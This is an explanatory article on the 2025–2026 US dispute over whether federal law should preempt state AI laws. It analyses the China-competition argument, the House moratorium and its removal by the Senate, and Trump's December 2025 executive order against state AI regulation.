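# The China-competition argument for replacing US state AI laws with national oversight, 2025–2026

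## State AI laws, federal preemption and the claim about China

The United States has a growing number of state laws on artificial intelligence but no general federal one. Since 2025, there has been a dispute over whether the federal government should override the state laws. Supporters of an override argue that the country needs one national set of AI rules, rather than as many as fifty state ones, to stay ahead of China. President Donald Trump, much of the technology industry and some members of Congress have made this China-competition argument. Many state officials, including Republicans, reject it.

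States regulated AI first largely because Congress did not act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The laws cover chatbots that talk with children, employers' use of AI, and the precautions developers must take against a catastrophe. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) noted that legislators had retreated from some broader bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for bias in their systems, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them.

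### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemptive federal statutes shape banking, air transport, medical devices and car safety. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes two forms. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Or a court can infer displacement, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, or because a state law conflicts with federal law, so that a company cannot obey both or the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In both cases, the Supreme Court tries to determine Congress's purpose.

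An executive order therefore cannot cancel a state law, because it instructs federal officials and is not legislation. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 (Executive Order 14365) directed officials to oppose state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on grants, but it left the laws in place. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, wrote that it "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The law firm Cooley likewise told its clients in *Showdown* (2025) that a company must keep meeting its state duties unless a court pauses them or the state revokes them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican like Trump, posted that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress could in theory do so by statute, as LAist reported.

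Federal agencies can do slightly more than the President alone, since a valid federal regulation can displace state law. But an agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and opponents dispute how far those powers extend. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has done so consistently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws in the preceding year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

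If Congress passes a federal AI law, much of its effect on state laws will depend on whether it sets a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose a federal law gave AI developers thirty days to report a serious incident, while one state allowed ten days and another sixty. A floor would override the sixty-day rule but leave the ten-day rule in place. A ceiling would override both, so developers in every state would have thirty days.

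The floor in this example is not much of a burden for a company with customers in every state, because a developer that reports within ten days complies everywhere. Compliance is harder when state rules differ in kind or conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example at a panel on 1 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages but limit the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. A company cannot resolve that conflict by being stricter. A floor also raises the question of who decides whether a state law that is merely different counts as "more protective".

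The choice is live. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two lead sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that turned the clause into a floor, and Broadband Breakfast asked the obvious question: does a floor leave industry with the same patchwork it has now? ("Patchwork" is the supporters' word for differing AI laws in many states.)

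Preemption can also be wide or narrow. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act as introduced preempted state laws only on the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, and left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and state purchasing to the states. A moratorium is much wider, because it bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and it need not come with any federal rules. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate removed it.

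### The argument in five steps

Supporters usually put the China-competition argument in a sentence or two. Trump's version, when he signed the December 2025 order, was that "China is unified because they have one vote", the vote of President Xi Jinping, as NewsNation reported in *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The American lead over China in AI matters a great deal, and the United States could lose it.
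2. State AI laws slow American developers down.
3. What slows American developers helps China.
4. National rules would slow them less.
5. Only the displacement of state law can deliver those national rules in a form that works.

Most of this is in the first section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). There Trump said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" (the text does not name China), blamed "excessive State regulation" for holding companies back, and called for Congress to help set "a minimally burdensome national standard". He also accused states of forcing ideological bias into AI models and of regulating beyond their own borders. Those complaints don't depend on competition with China, so they are not part of the argument here.

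The first step rests on the idea that AI might determine military strength, intelligence gathering and control of the industries that other industries depend on. Supporters need to show only that the US lead over China is small relative to these stakes, not that China is about to overtake the United States.

The best case for the second step rests on the combined burden of state laws and uncertainty about future ones, even if no single law is burdensome. A developer designing a product to sell next year has to guess which pending bills will pass. Only about one in nine of the bills introduced in 2025 became law, but nobody could say in January which ones would. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a press release from the industry group CCIA, says that companies operating across state lines face varying definitions, obligations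 and enforcement standards, which can raise compliance costs and make new technology harder to develop. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

The third step, which supporters tend to leave unstated because they find it obvious, is that delay matters more in a race than in an ordinary industry. If a rule delays American firms by a month, their Chinese rivals keep advancing during that month, and if AI systems help to build their successors, a small delay now could become a larger one later. This assumes that the delay affects the work that decides the race, rather than something peripheral, such as the launch of a hiring tool.

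The fourth step is partly arithmetic, because national oversight would mean one set of definitions, one form to fill in and one regulator to ask. It also depends on a separate prediction about what Congress would write.

The fifth point addresses the objection that states could agree among themselves, or that Congress could pass a good law and leave state laws in place. States sometimes copy one another's statutes, but no legislature can bind another or its own successor, so an agreement among all fifty would last only until one state changed course. A federal law without preemption would give companies a fifty-first set of rules. On this view, the federal law has to be a ceiling that states cannot exceed, at least on the matters it covers.

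A person can accept the first of these steps without accepting the others, and can draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published a statement that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". In that statement, the same rivalry with China is a reason for more federal oversight of developers.

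### Speed, scale and coherence

People who make the argument often have different harms in mind, and evidence against one of them can leave the others untouched.

One version of the argument is that complying with state laws delays the release of American models. Engineers have to write reports and lawyers have to review releases, so a model that is ready in March might not come out until May. This version mainly concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable models, because they compete directly with Chinese laboratories. Testing it would mean looking for releases that state laws have delayed and comparing the delay with the size of the American lead.

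Another argument concerns company size. A firm of twelve people cannot pay a team to follow fifty legislatures, as a large company can. The order singles out start-ups for this reason, and Schruers argued on the December panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This is plausible as a point about business, but its link to China is less direct, since very few small firms train frontier models. A supporter has to argue that the American advantage also depends on how quickly thousands of ordinary companies adopt AI, or that one of today's start-ups will become a frontier developer. The argument also depends on which laws are in question, because a law can exempt small firms altogether. The FRONTIER Act would reach only developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations, a threshold far beyond a typical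 start-up.

The coherence version rests less on cost than on powers that states lack. Only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to test whether a model could help an enemy attack a military network or build a weapon, and only it can bargain with Beijing or restrict what American firms sell to China. Washington has begun to act on this. In the days before House members released a draft AI bill in June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). Some defenders of state law accept much of this version. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who wants his state to regulate AI developers, told the December panel that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal responsibility. The remaining dispute is over whether a federal testing programme would work only if states had no AI rules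 of their own. A state rule requiring developers to publish their safety plans might interfere with federal testing, or might not affect it at all.

### Uniform rules and light rules

The phrase "minimally burdensome national standard" combines two separate aims, having the same rules in every state and having few of them. A strict federal law that barred states from going further would end the patchwork of state laws as completely as a lenient one, but it could slow developers more than the patchwork did.

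Some people do want a strict national standard. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should identify the strongest protections states have passed and match them in national law. The draft bill of June 2026 was somewhere in between. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development. Schruers said the industry's aim was uniformity and that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective".

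The White House's choice of targets suggests that it wants light regulation more than uniform regulation. In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recalled. But the December order tells officials to go after "onerous" state laws, and lets them list with approval the state laws that promote innovation. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 asked for preemption of state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). A mild state law that differed from every other state's would add to the patchwork without being "onerous" or imposing "undue burdens". Bullock thinks the term "federal framework" is tactical. He wrote that advocates of a ban on state AI policy have started calling it that because federal AI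 policy is more popular than a ban.

This distinction determines which version of the argument a bill would satisfy. Small firms that cannot follow fifty sets of rules would gain from any single set they can afford to meet, even a fairly demanding one. A frontier developer worried about losing months wants fewer duties, and may prefer four lenient state laws to one strict federal statute. For the coherence version, the strictness of the rules matters little as long as the federal government runs the tests.

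### The claim for the states

State officials counter that they know local conditions and act sooner. Both sides were already making these arguments in November 2025, when the order was still a draft. *White House threatens states with lawsuits over AI regulation* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that supporters wanted harmonised oversight to compete with rivals such as China, while state officials and local experts replied that regional differences are essential to managing risks that change fast.

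For frontier models, local knowledge is the weaker part of this reply, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous in Utah and in New York. Local knowledge matters more for rules on how AI is used in schools, hiring, insurance or policing, where states already write most of the rules and hear the complaints. Fiefia made a similar distinction, leaving children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

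The stronger half of the argument is about speed, and it uses the supporters' own concern against them. State lawmakers point to the years in which Congress tried and failed to legislate on privacy and social media. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", where one state tries a rule, others see what happens, and Congress can adopt the version that worked. He said of a proposal to hold off state laws for three years that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found a similar timing problem in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The bill would have displaced state laws immediately, but the private inspection market it relied on to check developers' safety work would have taken years to set up.

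Supporters of preemption largely accept that Congress is slow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours preemption, called Congress "a dysfunctional mess" in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, and gave that as the reason the White House had to act alone. State officials conclude from the same slowness that they should keep their laws until Congress passes a replacement. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, agreed with both sides, writing that one national standard would be preferable but that no federal framework exists.

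## The attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, May to December 2025

On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how the United States could stay ahead in AI. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He promised a bill that would, among other things, "prevent needless state overregulation". After the hearing, he said that the consequences of losing to China would be "catastrophic", Fox Business reported in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. On 13 May, a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

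Most of Cruz's evidence, though, came from Europe. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, mainly because of technology and shale energy. He also blamed European regulation for the small share of AI start-up funding that goes to European firms. He cited the rivalry with China to explain why speed mattered, but his evidence that rules reduce speed concerned Europe-wide technology policy, not American states' AI laws.

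Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, linked state laws to competition with China more directly. She said that California, Texas and other states had considered burdensome AI frameworks while the American lead over China was shrinking to "about only 6 months", and asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how a patchwork of state laws would affect the country's competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" and wanted one light federal framework instead. When Lummis asked whether any other witness disagreed, none did. Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, added that a firm might build an expensive data centre and then be unable to use it fully because of the state's rules.

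This is the most direct testimony for the claim that state laws slow American developers, but it is a forecast from people whose companies would gain from lighter rules. In his answer, Altman did not name any model that a state law had held back. When senators asked the same witnesses open questions about how to win, state law hardly came up. Tim Sheehy of Montana asked what they needed from the government, in five words or fewer. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked for more electricians and broader AI education, and Intrator wanted it to be easier to build large projects. Altman later listed infrastructure ahead of light regulation, and said that if the country got infrastructure wrong, he did not think "anything else we do can help".

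The harshest language at the hearing was about a narrower danger, that developers would need the government's permission first. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "prior approval" process, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and warned against preapproval by states as well. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. A law that makes a company disclose that its chatbot is a machine does not make the company wait for permission, so this testimony is weak evidence against such laws.

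Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" on state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that "one Federal approach" sounded great. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, asked for an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and reviews before release. They were describing federal rules in place of state ones, which was different from what the House was about to vote on.

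### The House moratorium

The ban was one clause in a tax and spending package of more than a thousand pages, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the clause, reprints the text in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). For ten years, no state or local government could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though legislatures could still pass such laws. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. It set no safety, testing or disclosure rules for developers in place of the state ones.

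The clause made few exceptions. It spared any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, provided they put no special burden on it. The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to cover plenty of software that few people would call AI. It included any process based on "statistical modeling" or "data analytics" that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

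Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had her office list the laws at risk. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* includes:

- Colorado's law requiring reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI;
- bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and several cities;
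- the right to opt out of automated profiling, which seventeen states give consumers;
- civil claims over sexual or election deepfakes, including one that Montana created for candidates;
- Maryland's conditions on the AI systems that state agencies buy.

Cantwell was campaigning against the ban, but its wording supports most of her examples. She marked some of the others as doubtful, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers against imitations of their voices.

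Very little on this list bears on a race with China. Colorado's ban on landlords using software to set rents, for example, has no obvious benefit for Chinese laboratories. California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data affects frontier developers more directly. Supporters of the moratorium could still use the adoption argument that Cruz made at the May hearing, since rules on hiring or lending software might slow companies' use of AI. But they would need evidence about each kind of rule, and the moratorium would have suspended nearly all of them together.

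The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* attributes the split largely to party. The package also covered taxes and immigration, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI. Not every supporter of the clause relied on the China argument. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican senator, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce.

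### The Senate version and the broadband money

Moreno also doubted that the clause could get through Senate procedure. The package was a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Byrd rule limits such bills to budget matters, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws does not clearly qualify.

Senate Commerce Republicans therefore tied the ban to federal funding. Their text of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections, and required states to pause their AI rules to qualify for it (Roll Call, 2025). The ban covered about as wide a range of laws as before, but a state could now, in theory, refuse it.

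The main dispute in June was whether a state could refuse the pause in practice. Cruz's committee insisted that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. Cantwell replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text applied to all of the BEAD programme's existing $42.45 billion. Her example was Utah, which had already been allocated $317 million and had AI disclosure laws. On her reading, Utah could not pass the money on to broadband companies until it certified that it would stop enforcing those laws, even if it did not ask for new funding.

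Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, took a position between these two in *The AI Moratorium*. They concluded that a state that took any of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole BEAD grant. A state that took none was at risk only if the Commerce Department withdrew its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, because any replacement money would carry the new condition. They also thought that private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws. If they were right, Cantwell overstated the danger to states like Utah, but accepting a share of the $500 million would still have been a bad bargain for a state that wanted to keep its AI laws.

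Cruz's own state, Texas, was one of those. Its governor, Greg Abbott, had just signed a sweeping AI law, which The Texas Tribune (2025) said would probably put the state's share of the new fund at risk.

### Why Republicans broke away

By late June, opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that more than 260 state legislators had called the ban "reckless". The attorneys general objected as enforcers of consumer law. On 18 June, Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, hosted a public discussion with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee about the AI harms from which the ban would leave consumers unprotected. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American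 Progress also opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Cantwell.

Republican senators gave domestic reasons for opposing the ban. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their states already had valuable AI laws, or worried about the broadband grants. The Markup (2025) also reported concerns about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Rand Paul of Kentucky called the ban federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. Blackburn wanted to protect recording artists, a large constituency in Nashville, and laws against child sexual abuse material. Cruz responded in his talking points that states were "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This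 repeated the European comparison but did not address Blackburn's objection, since a law against copying a singer's voice has little in common with European technology regulation.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that would shorten the pause from ten years to five. As The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported, it would also exempt state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights. However, an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote the same evening that this test would cause a lot of litigation, and that the text did not seem to protect the laws it was supposed to exempt. More than 130 organisations made a similar complaint in a letter included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz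 AI Moratorium Amendment*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the pause, told Reason that the new wording made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive. The wording allows both readings, which was a problem for a senator who wanted certainty.

Blackburn withdrew late the next evening. She said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment she and Cantwell sponsored to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

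The 99 votes to remove the ban overstate the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal had fallen through. When he withdrew the compromise, he named China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader among those who "hated the moratorium". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he left out the Republican governors and attorneys general.

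The vote shows that invoking China was not enough to move Republicans who had a particular state law to defend. Senators could vote this way without doubting that the United States was in a race with China. Cantwell had said at the May hearing that "we want to win against China", and after the vote she called for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Blackburn accepted preemption in principle but wanted Congress to pass the federal protections first.

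The Senate never had to decide whether state AI laws help China, since senators may reject a badly written bill even if the argument for it is sound. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the ban, later blamed its failure on "serious drafting flaws and procedural issues". If that is right, a better bill might have had more success with the same argument.

### The AI Action Plan and the defence bill

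The White House soon pressed states by other means. Its AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, called for a review of each state's "AI regulatory climate" to see whether it undermined the purpose of federal funding. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to look into whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The White House promised to respect state laws that were not "unduly restrictive to innovation", but the plan hardly explained the phrase. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) reported that Trump promoted the plan as a route to dominance over China.

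Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government thought the plan's force depended on details it left out. Mackenzie Arnold said that conditions on strictly AI-related grants would matter little, while a reading that included broadband money would be "a much larger cudgel". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that the FCC had any authority over AI, because it has none over social media. The administration had not carried out the funding threat by mid-November, according to Quinlan.

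Supporters in Congress also kept trying to block state AI laws. At a hearing in September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, called the varying state laws "anti-innovation" and said they favoured big companies that can afford to comply (Roll Call). Cruz presented a framework for AI policy there, but did not say what a federal standard to replace state laws would contain. In the House, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a bill of 16 September, paired a temporary moratorium with a national framework "to sustain American leadership".

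The next serious attempt came through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and to which members often attach unrelated measures. On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws. He had not released the wording when Quinlan wrote two days later, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws it would block. Trump backed the plan on social media, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

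Less than a month later he said the United States was "winning by a lot", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*. The two remarks can both be true only if state laws could quickly erase a large lead. That is a stronger claim than Lummis made in May, when she put the lead at six months.

Schatz called the defence-bill language a "poison pill", and Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said that no argument could connect it to defence. Walter's claim goes too far, because the China-competition argument is an attempt to make that connection. A defence bill is where one would expect the argument to work best, but Congress again left preemption out of the final bill, despite what Axios described as intense pressure from Trump, his staff and the technology industry.

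This defeat is harder to interpret than the one in July, because party leaders settled it in negotiations and members never voted on the clause. Some of the resistance again came from Trump's own side. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, told Axios that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had "face-planted twice" trying to push "AI Amnesty" through bills that Congress had to pass. By then the White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws, and the order did not need a vote in Congress.

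## The threat of lawsuits and the executive order of December 2025

On 19 November 2025, the day after Trump endorsed the plan to use the defence bill, the White House circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. It would have set up a Justice Department unit to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from them. Jacobs's report that the White House was threatening states with lawsuits referred to this draft, which Trump had not yet signed.

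Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* gave the full text of the draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft was blunter than the order Trump eventually signed. According to the copy in *Rumored Trump EO*, it said that "national security demands that we win this race". It attacked California's new disclosure law for frontier developers as the product of a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe. It blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that people spread alarm to get rules that suit them. It also complained that the most restrictive states could dictate policy for the whole country.

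Transformer pointed out that the plan to sue states for burdening interstate commerce was similar to an idea published in September by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had pushed for preemption.

By 21 November the White House had put the draft on hold, according to two sources in Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025). NewsNation wrote that Republican leaders had reportedly asked Trump to wait while they tried to get preemption into the defence bill. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that the draft was also likely to divide Republican members of Congress, some of whom wanted to protect their states' internet grants. DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, were already calling preemption a bailout for big technology companies. Marjorie Taylor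 Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that "federalism must be preserved".

After Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, Trump returned to the order. On 8 December he posted that there should be "only One Rulebook" if the country was to keep its lead in AI. According to Axios, populist conservatives sent the White House two alternative drafts that week, without success. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

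Before Trump signed the order, the White House cut the draft's attack on California, its line about national security, and its count of more than 1,000 state AI bills. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, described that count as often repeated but disputed. Trump now stressed the burden on start-ups. The draft had aimed the new Justice Department unit at state AI laws in general, while the signed order limited it to laws inconsistent with the order's policy.

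The White House also deleted "uniform" from the order's statement of policy, which in the draft had called for a "minimally burdensome, uniform national policy framework". The word remains in the section on legislation, so the change may mean little. But officials have to measure state laws against the policy statement, so they now have to look for burdens rather than differences between states.

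### What Trump told federal agencies to do

The order's first section links AI leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains", and asserts that companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order gives no example of a model or product that a state law had delayed. Trump named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. He also credited his administration with bringing in "trillions of dollars of investments". That fits poorly with the claim that state rules were thwarting the industry, although he could reply that the most burdensome laws had yet to take effect.

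Trump gave Attorney General Pam Bondi thirty days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The argument about interstate commerce relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Arnold and Bullock wrote that a law would probably fail this test if it put heavy requirements on out-of-state developers while exempting local ones. They expected the laws the White House had named, and the best-known state laws on frontier safety, to survive. California's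 law would be an odd example of protecting local firms, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all headquartered there.

The argument that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws had less legal support. Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, said in Northey and Clark's *Trump goes to war with states over AI* (2025) that no federal law "categorically preempts the states in this arena". A court would have to compare each state law with a particular federal rule.

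Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ninety days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws that conflicted with the order's policy, and to pick out those the task force should challenge. Trump did not define "onerous", but he required the list to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. Neither category depends on how much a law costs or how long it delays a product, although the order was meant to help the United States win the AI race. Lutnick could therefore have to list a cheap disclosure rule, but could leave out an expensive testing requirement if he did not consider it onerous.

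Lutnick's department also had to deny states with onerous laws their "non-deployment" money under BEAD, as far as federal law allowed. States use this money for purposes other than building internet connections. The threat was therefore smaller than some coverage suggested, such as Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*, which described it as covering states' shares of the whole programme. Still, more than 160 legislators from 28 states had written the week before to defend the non-deployment funds. Their letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges*, listed uses including cybersecurity, telehealth, training telecoms workers and "building AI infrastructure". Withholding the money could therefore slow the AI industry, which the order was meant to speed up.

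Trump's order required the notice announcing the broadband conditions to explain how differing state AI laws threatened the broadband programme. The order therefore assumed that the laws were a threat before the department had studied whether they were.

Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money. A state that already had a conflicting law could still qualify without repealing it by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Applied grant by grant, these conditions would resemble the moratorium that Congress had rejected.

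Trump also assigned work to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's chairman had ninety days to explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it makes a model less accurate to satisfy a state, and that a state cannot require what federal law forbids. This addresses Trump's complaint about ideological bias but has very little to do with China.

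The FCC's assignment came closer to a national standard. Within ninety days of the Commerce Department's list, the FCC chairman had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC had the authority, which critics doubted, frontier developers could face one set of reporting duties instead of several. *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) gives assessments by four analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. One of them, Scott Singer, thought a federal system for reporting AI incidents was the most likely result of the order. He noted that California's law already had a mechanism for deferring to a federal standard.

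Finally, Trump told Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to prepare a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. He set no deadline. The bill was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The leaked draft had contained none of these exemptions.

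The order's exemptions apply only to the proposed bill. Nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Lutnick from listing one. At the signing, Sacks said the administration would not push back on children's safety laws, but that promise did not limit officials' powers. The Center for American Progress objected that the order did not uphold the administration's promises on child safety and data centres. Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the exemptions "hollow carveouts".

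### What Trump, Sacks and Cruz said about China

The order refers only to "adversaries", but Trump repeatedly talked about China at the signing ceremony. He said "there's only going to be one winner here", probably the United States or China. Failing to act would be "the greatest gift to China" that it had ever received, according to IANS's *Trump signs AI order to curb state rules*. The White House fact sheet repeated his November warning that China would "easily catch us" without one federal standard, and added that American companies should not face restrictions that their international competitors do not face.

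Trump mainly argued that companies needed "a central source of approval" because none could get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". He said a single "hostile actor" could stop a project. He named California, New York and Illinois, and called Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, unreasonable.

Needing every state's permission would be a serious problem for companies, but in the remarks that reporters quoted, Trump did not name a state AI law that requires permission. If one state did refuse approval, the company would lose only that state's market, unless it had no way to withhold the product from that state alone. The order also did not create the central source of approval that he described. It told agencies to challenge state laws and left Congress to decide whether any federal body would grant approvals.

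Trump also gave two accounts of China within a few seconds. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying "China has a central source of approval", and then "I don't think they have any approval. They just go and build". If China's strength is a single decision-maker, the United States should centralise its rules, though they could still be strict. Trump seemed to accept this when he said that the one source could also disapprove. But a federal approval process would be a handicap too if China's strength is that nobody needs approval.

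"They just go and build" sounds like a remark about data centres. Companies do need permits for those, but only where they build, not in all fifty states, and Trump had told his advisers to leave most state law on data centres alone.

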